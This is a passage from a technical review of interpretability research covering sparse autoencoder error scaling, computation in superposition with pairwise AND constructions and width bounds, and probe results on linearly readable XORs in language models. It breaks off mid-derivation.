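A larger dictionary might also use its new latents for features it already represents. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. If such a feature is common, covering it more finely can reduce the total loss more than learning a rare feature would.

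To model this, suppose that giving a curved feature $n$ latents leaves an error proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If every feature behaves this way, the outcome depends on whether $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. When it is larger, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. When $\beta$ is smaller, the number of features found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

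With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 100 times larger would find only 25 times as many features. A single curved feature can be enough to cause this kind of shortfall. In one simulation where all the other features were simple directions, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

This depends on the feature's shape. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the autoencoders could use more than 10,000 latents on some spheres. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, the autoencoders stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along the axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument that curved features do little harm in practice.

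They also looked for crowded latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries, since atoms along the same curve should point in similar directions. In some dictionaries, only 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, and in the one dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours were never active. This is evidence against extreme crowding but not milder crowding. However, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that atoms for different parts of a curve need not have similar directions.

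Bhalla and colleagues tested this more directly in Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For concepts such as years, colours and temperatures, they added latents one at a time and measured how well these rebuilt the curve. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Dictionaries therefore use extra latents on curved features, but the experiment doesn't show how many rare features they miss as a result.

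Curvature may also explain why some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, it estimated how many dimensions the activations locally occupy and how strongly the surface they form curves. In the larger model, curvature alone predicted 87 percent of the variation between layers in how much a wider dictionary helped, even for layers left out of the fit.

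Dimension and curvature are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also generated 150 artificial surfaces to vary each separately. Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. However, the largest dictionary had only 4,096 latents, and enough latents can approximate a smooth curve to any accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that error declines slowly than that it has a permanent floor.

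### Imperfect encoders and structure that isn't sparse

Engels and colleagues tested how much the encoder contributes to the error on Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds one atom at a time and readjusts the values of those already chosen. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent and barely changed the nonlinear part, so the encoder's choice of atoms is probably not the main source of error, at least in those dictionaries.

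The dictionary's atoms could still be wrong. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which even an optimal dictionary leaves a feature in the error, because representing it would increase the sparsity penalty more than it reduced the reconstruction error. In the paper's experiments, dictionaries of several sizes were trained on web text and tested on computer code. They left structure in the error that they could usefully have represented, most clearly around whitespace, so some of the error reflects the choice of training data.

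The remaining possibility is that activation vectors contain a dense component, spread over too many directions for a few atoms to capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when variation is spread evenly over $n$ perpendicular directions, $K$ active atoms can capture at most a share of about $K \log n / n$. With 64 active atoms and the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, that is roughly 15 percent.

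Leo Gao and colleagues compared real activations with pure noise. For GPT-2 small, the error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.26}$ as the number of latents $m$ grew, but for Gaussian noise of the same dimension it fell only as $m^{-0.04}$. A dictionary 100 times larger would remove 70 percent of the error in the first case and 17 percent in the second. GPT-2's activations therefore have much more sparse structure than noise. But if they also have a modest dense component, the error from it would hardly shrink as dictionaries grew, and could produce the floor that Gao and colleagues saw in their larger experiments.

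Engels and colleagues tried to estimate the dense component separately from the autoencoder's mistakes. They used an existing dictionary's output as artificial activation vectors, whose true atoms they knew, and passed these vectors through the autoencoder again with some atoms removed. They added noise to the vectors to represent dense structure and to the reconstructions to represent the autoencoder's mistakes. Their estimates of the two correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But the method failed on sums of random directions, so it may not be reliable for real activations.

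In this test, the nonlinear error mostly tracked the autoencoder's mistakes. If the same is true of real activations, the part of the error that stays constant as dictionaries grow comes mainly from flaws in the method. Dense structure would appear mostly in the linear part, together with features the dictionary hasn't learned yet. The fitted curve for Gemma 2 9B levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain in even the largest dictionaries. To test whether that remainder counts against the strong claim, researchers would have to remove it from the network without also removing rare features, and a linear prediction of the error can't separate the two.

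## Computing logical functions with shared neurons

The storage bounds discussed earlier assume that the features are already in the activation vector, but a network first has to compute them. In computation in superposition, a layer computes more new features than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them. If networks couldn't do this, each layer could add at most about one new nonlinear feature per neuron, and dictionaries with millions of atoms would be much less plausible.

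In an early example, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each input. Computing one absolute value takes two neurons, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The network had fewer neurons than inputs, but when the inputs were sparse, it learned to share neurons among them. According to Shi and colleagues, where a shared neuron raised the wrong output, another neuron lowered it, and a final ReLU set any negative result to zero.

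### Readings that the next layer can use

A common test of whether a feature is linear is whether a plane separates the activation vectors that have it from those that don't. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the next layer can easily use the feature. Suppose the reading along some direction is between 0.01 and 10 when a feature is present, and between −10 and −0.01 when it is absent, so a plane separates the two cases. Suppose also that a neuron in the next layer has to detect whether two such features are both present by adding their readings. If both are present with readings of 0.01, the total is 0.02. If one is present with a reading of 10 and the other is absent with a reading of −0.01, the total is 9.99. The neuron should fire only in the first case, but no bias can make it do so because the total is higher in the second.

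Extra neurons only partly solve the problem. The smaller of the two readings is positive exactly when both features are present, and three neurons can compute it:

$$\min(r_1, r_2) = \text{ReLU}(r_1) - \text{ReLU}(-r_1) - \text{ReLU}(r_1 - r_2)$$

But the result may be only 0.01 above zero, so a little interference can reverse the answer.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) state a stronger result in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, that for some separable features, no single layer of any width can make their AND (true when both inputs are true) separable. Their example uses two numbers between −1 and 1, with the features "the first number is positive" and "the second number is positive". The example doesn't prove the result, because the three neurons above separate the AND here too. But their reasoning shows that no layer can give a reading near 1 whenever both numbers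 are positive and near 0 otherwise, since a layer's output can't jump as a number crosses zero.

Hänni and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition. A feature $f_k$, which is always 0 or 1, is $\varepsilon$-linearly represented if there is a reading vector $r_k$ such that, for every input $x$,

$$|r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the readings of two features add up to more than 1.8 if both are present and less than 1.2 if only one is. A neuron that adds the readings and has a bias of −1.2 therefore outputs more than 0.6 when both are present and 0 when only one is. The definition is also stricter than the one used in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which allowed a ReLU on each reading and averaged the error over inputs.

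### Computing every pairwise AND

In the main task that Hänni and colleagues study, there are $m$ features, at most $s$ of which are active on any input, and a single layer must make the AND of every pair readable. The obvious solution gives each pair of features $a$ and $b$ its own neuron, which computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

Their construction has each neuron read many inputs, and averages over neurons to reduce the resulting errors. In a small version, $n$ neurons all read $a$ and $b$, and each also reads a different third input $c_j$:

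$$\text{neuron}_j = \text{ReLU}(a + b + c_j - 1)$$

The reading for "$a$ and $b$" is the average of the $n$ outputs. With ten neurons, it behaves as follows:

| Active inputs | Outputs of the ten neurons | Reading for "$a$ and $b$" |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | All are 1 | 1 |
| $a$ and one $c_j$ | One is 1, the rest are 0 | 0.1 |
| $a$, $b$ and one $c_j$ | One is 2, the rest are 1 | 1.1 |
| Only $a$, or only some of the $c_j$ | All are 0 | 0 |

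The interference from one active $c_j$ is $1/n$. If at most $s$ inputs are active, the error is never more than $(s-1)/n$, so keeping it below 0.1 with three active inputs takes more than 20 neurons.

Using 20 neurons for one AND is wasteful unless they also do other work. The neuron that reads $a$, $b$ and $c_1$ can also help to compute "$a$ and $c_1$" and "$b$ and $c_1$". A neuron that reads 50 inputs can help with 1,225 pairs. In the full construction, a layer of $N$ neurons has random connections, and each neuron reads each input with probability

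$$p = \frac{\log^2 m}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This probability $p$ must be large enough that each pair of inputs shares enough neurons for a good average, but small enough that other inputs interfere little. Here each pair shares about $p^2N = \log^4 m$ neurons. Any third input connects to only about a fraction $p$ of those neurons, so if it is active together with one member of the pair, it adds about $p$ to the reading. This interference shrinks as the layer gets wider, because $p$ does.

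Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $s$, a width of order $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. This grows more slowly than any positive power of $m$, even though the number of pairs grows like $m^2$. If the inputs are in superposition, the neurons receive them only approximately, and the sufficient width rises to about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Longer calculations need additional layers to correct errors, which could otherwise grow exponentially with depth. A network of width about $m^{2/3}s^2$ that alternates AND layers with error-correction layers can imitate a logical circuit with $m$ gates per layer on almost all sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues note that this result has only a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

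They also warn against treating these formulas as practical estimates. For a million features, $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion, compared with the 500 billion neurons needed to give each pair its own. But if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ raises the first figure to 2.5 trillion, five times the second. The unknown constants could change this comparison, but the theorem describes growth at very large sizes, and we can infer little from it about a layer of a few thousand neurons.

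### ANDs in untrained networks

Even random connections can make ANDs readable. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights and no biases very probably represents every pairwise AND to within $\varepsilon$ if its width is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

To see why, take a simplified case in which every weight is 1 or −1 at random. For any two inputs, some neurons give both the same weight, and others give them opposite weights. The reading for the AND is the average output of the same-weight neurons minus the average output of the opposite-weight neurons.

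| Active inputs | Same-weight average | Opposite-weight average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When both inputs are active, half of the neurons that give them the same weight output 2 and half output 0, while the inputs cancel in neurons that give them opposite weights. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but averaging over $N$ neurons shrinks the noise roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

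A probe can therefore find the AND of two concepts in a layer that never learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain why probes find arbitrary XORs in language models, and they recommend caution about how many sparse autoencoder features a model uses. Under the strong claim, a feature must have a function in the network, so an AND that a probe can read but no later layer uses isn't a feature.

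### Why computing takes more width than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound on the width of a network design that can compute any list of $d'$ pairwise ANDs when its weights are set appropriately. The order of the list matters because it determines which output represents which AND.

The proof counts the possible tasks. There are $1{,}000{,}000!$ ways to order a list of a million ANDs, and each order needs different weights. Distinguishing that many orders takes $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000!)$ bits, or about 18.5 million. If the weights form one square matrix with 8 bits per weight, the layer must be at least 1,520 neurons wide.

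In general, the number of bits grows like $d' \log d'$, so a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight needs a width of order $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$. The bound keeps this form even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the relevant inputs below one half. In contrast, a width of order $\log d'$ is enough to store which of the $d'$ outputs are active if only a few are active at once.

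Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with a width of order $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$. For most ANDs, they send both inputs to a random set of neurons, which switch on strongly only if both inputs are active. Later steps average over the set and remove small values. The results are then exact, so errors don't accumulate over further layers. Inputs that appear in many ANDs need a different scheme, because their sets of neurons would overlap too much. The basic construction allows only two inputs to be active at once, and the width grows exponentially with that number.

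Shi and colleagues explain that the lower limit doesn't apply to the all-pairs construction, which makes about $m^2/2$ ANDs readable with a width of only about $\sqrt{m}$. There is only one list of all pairs, so the weights don't have to record which ANDs to compute.

Similarly, *Circuits in Superposition 2* embeds many small networks, or circuits, in one large network, assuming that few of them are active at once. The number of circuits that fit grows with the square of the large network's width, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially. Fewer circuits fit because an inactive circuit, though it has no activations, still has weights that can pass on noise from active circuits.

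### What this does to estimates of the number of features

Networks seem able to compute far fewer features than the storage bounds allow. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network with $n$ neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, and that the number of parameters is a good guide to the number of features. Hänni and colleagues informally estimate about $n^2$ features, and suggest that dictionary size should grow with the square of the layer's width.

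Activation vectors in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions. With all constants set to 1, $n^2$ is about 13 million and $n^2/\log_2 n$ is about 1.1 million. The largest dictionaries for this model have about a million latents, close to the lower estimate, but leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

These figures are only a rough guide. The lower limit is for a network design that can compute any list, but a trained model computes one particular set of features, which may follow patterns that take fewer bits to specify. A transformer layer also has several times $n^2$ weights, and the residual stream carries features from many earlier layers. A model with billions of parameters could still have a billion features in total, as Olah's argument about coffee shops implies. But researchers can't estimate the number by counting everything readable, because even a random layer makes huge numbers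 of unused ANDs readable.

### A hundred functions with fifty neurons

Constructions like these prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Braun and colleagues seemed to have a trained example, a network with 50 neurons that learned to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 sparse inputs. A residual stream carried the inputs to the output, so the neurons had to supply the 100 ReLUs.

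The obvious solution computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly, with one neuron each, and ignores the other 50. Active inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so ignoring a ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active. Averaged over all 100 functions, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution might depend less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called it compressed computation instead.

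Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the advantage. The network stored its inputs along 100 random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so each output picked up a little of the other inputs, and the neurons had to correct for this. In effect, their target was

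$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ depends on the overlaps. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with $M$ lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without $M$. The advantage also grew with the size of $M$, up to a point, and the neurons mostly read and wrote in the 50 or so directions that $M$ strengthened. Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully explain the learned weights, but the low error was no longer good evidence that 50 neurons were computing 100 ReLUs.

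In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then got a network to share its neurons by changing the training loss. They removed the residual stream, so the target was just 100 ReLUs. With the usual squared error, the network still computed half of them and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well.

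A simple example suggests why the power matters. Suppose a network can either compute one of two functions perfectly and make an error of 1 on the other, or share its neurons and make an error of 0.8 on both. Sharing raises the sum of the squared errors from 1 to 1.28, so a network trained to minimise squared error does better by ignoring one function. With fourth powers, sharing is better because it lowers the sum from 1 to 0.82. Every power above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, produced an even spread of errors.

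The learned solution resembles the random connections in the all-pairs construction. Each input strongly activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 inputs. To test this code, the researchers moved the activations caused by one input onto the neurons used by another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output then matched the second input. They could also rebuild the network almost completely from its pattern of connections and three numbers: a weight for strong connections, a weight for the rest, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's, compared with 28 times for the obvious solution.

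This is convincing evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, although the outputs rise only about 81 percent as steeply as true ReLUs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) independently supports the effect of the loss. It measures how much other features disturb the best linear reading of each feature in 400 small trained networks, relative to the theoretical minimum. The disturbance was 19 to 32 times the minimum with squared error, but only 0.02 percent above it with the fourth power of the error. Random directions also come very close to the minimum, so a clean reading doesn't require a specially learned arrangement.

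Language models are not trained with either of these losses. Whether they share neurons in this way may depend on how heavily their own loss penalizes a few large errors compared with many small ones.

### A dense circuit for the all-pairs task

In *Compressed Computation* (2025), Newgas trained networks on the all-pairs task, mostly with 100 inputs, three active at a time, and 1,000 neurons. At that size, a network has to compute 4,950 ANDs, about five per neuron. The networks learned a circuit in which every neuron reads every input and contributes to every output.

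Each neuron's weights take one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

| Active inputs | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
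| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. As in the random network, the reading compares neurons that treat the two inputs alike with neurons that treat them differently. Newgas found a similar pattern of readings after freezing the first layer at its random starting weights. The learned two-valued weights improved the loss over the frozen ones only by a constant factor, so much of the network's performance came from learning the readings, for which it had a separate layer of 10 million weights. Because of that layer, the network was short of neurons but not of parameters, so it doesn't test Adler and Shavit's limit.

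The circuit stayed dense even when the layer had enough neurons for each pair of inputs to have its own. Newgas estimates that connecting each input to more neurons makes individual neurons noisier, but when few inputs are active, averaging over more neurons more than makes up for the noise. Training also penalised large weights, which favours spreading a computation across many neurons. With ten or more active inputs, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, especially when they had no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4.

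Dense circuits may be much less useful in deeper networks. *Circuits in Superposition 2* argues that the largest errors appear only from the second layer on, when noise from inactive circuits feeds back into active ones. A network with a single computing layer never has to suppress this noise. One of the researchers behind the paper expects that each circuit in a multilayer network must use only a small fraction of the neurons. The earlier finding that MLP neurons in language models are sparse and predictable also suggests that real models don't rely mainly on circuits this dense.

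### Signs of error correction in language models

A network that computes in superposition over many layers has to remove interference without removing its features. A small change along a feature direction should therefore affect later layers more than a change of the same size in another direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction in six language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

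They turned activation vectors in an early layer towards a chosen direction until the activations near the end of the model changed by a set amount. They then repeated this with mixtures of two directions and summarised the results with an exponent $p$. If a model responds only to the overall size of a change, after allowing for how sensitive it is to each direction, $p$ is 2. If it responds specially to the two pure directions, a mixture has to be larger to have the same effect, and $p$ is above 2.

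$p$ was about 2.3 for directions calculated from contrasting prompts, such as sentences about men and women. It was smaller but still above 2 for atoms from a sparse autoencoder, and close to 2 for random directions and the directions of greatest variation.

The effect is small. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture of them must be about 5 percent larger than either one alone to have the same effect. The result supports the idea that models treat some directions specially, which the weak claim also predicts, but mechanisms other than computation in superposition could produce it.

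### Dense neurons and sparse features

Newgas's circuit is compatible with the strong claim even though every neuron takes part in every AND, because the claim requires the features to be sparse, not the neurons. When 3 of the 100 inputs are active, only 3 of the 4,950 ANDs are true. Each AND has its own reading vector, spread over the whole layer, and the next layer uses exactly those readings. The circuit is a problem for researchers who search for circuits as small sets of neurons or connections, because this network contains no such set.

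Compatibility is only weak support, because accurate readings don't prove that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions. When all inputs are 0 or 1, anyone can write the vector as such a sum by giving every input, pair and group of three its own direction. With three active inputs, the vector is then a constant plus exactly seven of the 166,750 directions, whatever the neurons compute. This also works for a random layer, so the existence of such a sum isn't evidence about what the network learned.

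For the strong claim to hold with only inputs and pairs as features, later layers must work just as well without the directions for groups of three. This is approximately true in Newgas's network, where those directions mainly contribute noise that the readings average out. Researchers don't know which combinations later layers use in a language model.

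## Linearly readable XORs that the network seems not to need

A random layer can make every pairwise AND readable, so a probe can find a function that no part of the network uses. In 2024 Sam Marks, who had worked on the truth probes described earlier, found something similar for XOR in a trained language model. XOR is harder than AND because a linear probe can't compute the XOR of two features from those features alone.

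### Four points in a plane

Let $a$ and $b$ be features with values 0 or 1, and plot them on the two axes of a plane. XOR is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two true points have the same midpoint as the two false points, (0.5, 0.5). A line separating the true points from the false points would need to have this midpoint on both sides, so no such line exists.

A third coordinate holding "$a$ and $b$" solves the problem:

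| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | $a + b - 2(a \text{ and } b)$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | false |

The four points no longer lie in one plane, so a weighted sum plus a constant can give them any four values. All 16 logical functions of $a$ and $b$ become readable, compared with 14 when the points lay in a plane.

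The third coordinate doesn't have to be an AND. Let $g$ be any quantity that depends on $a$ and $b$, and let

$$D = g(1,1) - g(1,0) - g(0,1) + g(0,0)$$

If $g$ is a constant plus separate contributions from $a$ and $b$, then $D$ is zero and $g$ doesn't help. For any other $g$, some weighted sum of $a$, $b$ and $g$, plus a constant, equals XOR. For example, a neuron that computes $g = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 0.5)$ outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so $D$ is 0.5, and $3a + 3b - 4g$ equals XOR. The weight on $g$ is always $-2/D$. If $D$ is only 0.01, the probe needs a weight of −200, which multiplies any noise in $g$ by 200.

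Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested the case without a third coordinate. They placed two binary features in 64 dimensions using a random linear map and a constant shift. A linear probe for whether the features matched (the negation of XOR) was right 50 percent of the time, while a probe that could also multiply coordinates was always right.

They then gave two small Pythia models sentences stating whether each of A, B and C was true, and trained a linear probe for each of the three. At every layer tested, computing the XOR of A and B from the probes' scores required products of two scores, and computing the XOR of all three required products of three. This computation used only the three scores, so a linearly readable XOR could still exist elsewhere in the activation vector, but it would have to come from something besides the directions for the basic features.

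### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Marks set out to refute a suggestion by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, that language models often make the XOR of two linearly readable features readable too, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Shah didn't expect this to hold for every pair.

The experiment used 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and 1,500 negated versions. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The three features were whether the statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop.

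The probes were perfect or nearly perfect for XORs as well as for the basic features. The most surprising result was for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which is true for affirmative statements by Alice and negated statements by Bob and has no obvious use in a model. Marks got similar results after moving the names to the end, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

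In another version, Marks computed the average activation vector of the negated statements and subtracted it from each negated statement's vector, then did the same for the affirmative statements. The two groups then had the same average, so a linear probe could no longer tell them apart well. Yet a linear probe could still read the XOR of "Alice" and "not". This probe had to score Alice higher than Bob in affirmative statements and lower in negated ones. The difference between the vectors for Alice and Bob must therefore have depended on whether the statement contained "not". If the activation vector were just the sum of a name vector, a negation vector and unrelated features, this difference would have been the same in both groups.

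Marks also shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned but preserved some statistical properties of the weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two was at most 75 percent. A probe can reach 75 percent without any XOR information by computing OR instead, which agrees with XOR in three of the four cases. The readable XOR therefore seems to depend on training.

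### A weaker replication and a flawed split

One researcher tried to replicate the result with a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, again labelled "Alice" or "Bob". Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment were each more than 90 percent accurate, but the accuracy of the probe for their XOR varied by layer and never exceeded 75 percent. This preliminary result is little evidence that the XOR was readable, because the "or" strategy would also achieve about 75 percent.

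Readers also noticed that some probes on the shuffled network were right much less than half the time, which shouldn't happen with independent test data. The cause was how Marks split the statements into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If all five true statements and three false ones land in the training set, a probe may learn that "India" suggests truth, but the two left for testing are both false.

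This flaw makes a probe that relies on accidental word patterns look worse than it is, so it can't easily explain near-perfect scores on XORs. Marks later repeated the probes on 10,000 inputs to check that a larger dataset avoided the below-chance scores. Accuracy on the training statements is meaningless in the smaller dataset, because a linear probe with 5,120 dimensions can generally fit any labels on 2,400 statements.

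### XORs that a model does need

One of Marks's XORs has an obvious use. The XOR of "not" and "true" is true exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. "Chicago is not in the United States" contains "not" and is false, so the XOR is true, and so is "Chicago is in the United States". A model could first work out whether the simpler statement is true and then reverse the answer.

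Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a direction in Llama-2 for whether a statement would be true without its "not", which is the XOR of truth and negation. On the city statements, this direction was perpendicular to the directions for truth and negation. The XOR is then another basic feature, and researchers call it an XOR only because they happened to label truth and negation first. Truth is likewise the XOR of negation and whether the statement would be true without the "not".

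To show that a model uses an XOR, researchers have to intervene on it. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, did this for a task in which the model reads an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and judges the claim "John visited PlaceA". If both describe the same event, the answer depends only on whether both or neither contain "not". With +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, the relation is the product

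$$\rho = p_{\text{assumption}} \times p_{\text{claim}}$$

which is +1 for "true" and −1 for "false". This is the XOR of the two negations with its sign reversed. If the events differ, the answer should be "cannot be determined" whatever the negations.

Qwen3-8B followed this pattern closely. In prompts with three assumptions, only one of which matched the claim, adding or removing "not" in the matching assumption changed the difference between the scores for "true" and "false" by 14.3 on average. The same edit to another assumption changed it by 0.4.

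Doan and colleagues then searched Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini for a 64-dimensional subspace that carried $\rho$. They replaced the activation vector's component in this subspace with the component from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed in line with $\rho$. Adding "not" to one sentence should reverse the answer, and adding it to both should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace that carried only one of the negations would fail. They found subspaces that passed in both models.

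Models can therefore compute an XOR and use it. But the relation didn't transfer reliably between prompts where the events matched and prompts where they didn't, so the subspace doesn't encode an XOR that works in every context. Doan and colleagues also chose the 64 dimensions in advance, so their result doesn't show whether the relation could be encoded along a single direction, as the strong claim requires.

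### Too many features, or no definition by readability

Marks's result creates a problem for anyone who treats every linearly readable property as a feature. If XORs of features are features, then XORs of those XORs should be too. Three features give three pairwise XORs and one XOR of all three. In general, $N$ features give $2^N - N - 1$ XORs of two or more features, so twenty features would imply more than a million others.

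With enough features, some of their XORs can't be linearly readable, probably those that combine many features. If every combination of the $N$ features can occur, no XOR is a weighted sum of the others, so reading all of them exactly takes at least $2^N - 1$ dimensions. The 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B are enough for 12 features but not 13. A probe that only has to separate true cases from false ones with a plane needs fewer dimensions, but by a theorem of Jürgen Forster the number still grows at least as fast as $2^{N/2}$, so 5,120 dimensions would be enough for at most 24 features.

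If even pairwise XORs counted as features, the activation vector could hardly be described as a sparse sum, as the strong claim requires. When 3 of 100 features are active, 291 pairwise XORs are true, because each active feature forms a true XOR with each of the 97 inactive ones. Only 3 pairwise ANDs are true on the same input. If XORs of any number of features are included, about half of them are true on any input with at least one active feature.

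We could instead call a readable property a feature only if the network uses it. Smith's version of the strong claim already requires a feature to have a function in the network, so Marks's XORs don't refute it. Under this definition, even thousands of accurate probes wouldn't establish any features without testing whether the network uses the properties they detect. Neuroscientists face the same question about combinations they can read from brain recordings.

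A network can also use information that probes read poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for image patches containing objects affected the model's answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those vectors accurately, but changing them had no effect on the answer. Tests of whether a network uses a property therefore can't be limited to properties that probes read well.

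### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the XOR is a by-product of the network computing one feature slightly differently when another is present. Attention could cause this, since each head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among tokens. Suppose a head copies information about both $a$ and $b$, writing $a$ at full strength when $a$ occurs alone but at half strength when $b$ is also present. Its output along the direction for $a$ is then $g = a - 0.5(a \text{ and } b)$. If separate copies of $a$ and $b$ are available elsewhere, a probe can compute $b - 3a + 4g$, which equals the XOR of $a$ and $b$.

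The shuffled network is evidence against the idea that any network of this design would produce readable XORs by chance, but the XORs could still be a by-product of learned computation. In a small simulation, a reader passed random inputs through ten untrained layers of ReLU neurons, and XORs became readable only if each input feature had many copies. Trained transformers often store the same information in many places, and shuffling their weights would destroy much of this repetition.

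Marks favoured a related explanation, in which the probe adds up many useful features that are weakly correlated with "$a$ and $b$". If $a$ is the first name "Michael" and $b$ the surname "Jordan", representing the combination is useful to a model, and a linear probe can then read XOR as well. The combination of "Alice" and "not" has no comparable use, but many weakly correlated features might together indicate its presence. Suppose each of 2,500 features has an average that differs by a tenth of a standard deviation depending on whether the combination is present. One such feature would identify the combination 52 percent of the time, but their sum would identify it more than 99 percent of the time if their noise were independent. Marks still found it surprising that so many features would be correlated with such an arbitrary combination.

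The third explanation is that early layers compute many XORs in case later layers need some of them. This is plausible for negation, since "not" often reverses a property, but much less so for "true" and "banana". The model would also need a procedure that combines basic features in pairs without going on to combine the results, or the number of XORs would explode. One reader predicted that if this explanation were right, training a model to be sparse or compressing it into a smaller one should remove the unused XORs.

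The explanation that requires the fewest assumptions is that the XORs of arbitrary pairs are a by-product of learned computation, whether or not correlated features contribute. The negation XORs probably need no special explanation, because they are useful to the model.

### Why probes still generalise

If arbitrary XORs were as prominent as basic features, linear probes should fail badly on new kinds of data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for $a$ on data in which $b$ is always false. The XOR of $a$ and $b$ is then identical to $a$, so the probe will use both. On new data where $b$ is true, the XOR is the opposite of $a$.

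To see how much this matters, let $A$, $B$ and $X$ be +1 when $a$, $b$ and their XOR are true and −1 when they are false. Suppose they lie along perpendicular directions of length 1:

$$h = s_a A\,u_a + s_b B\,u_b + s_x X\,u_x$$

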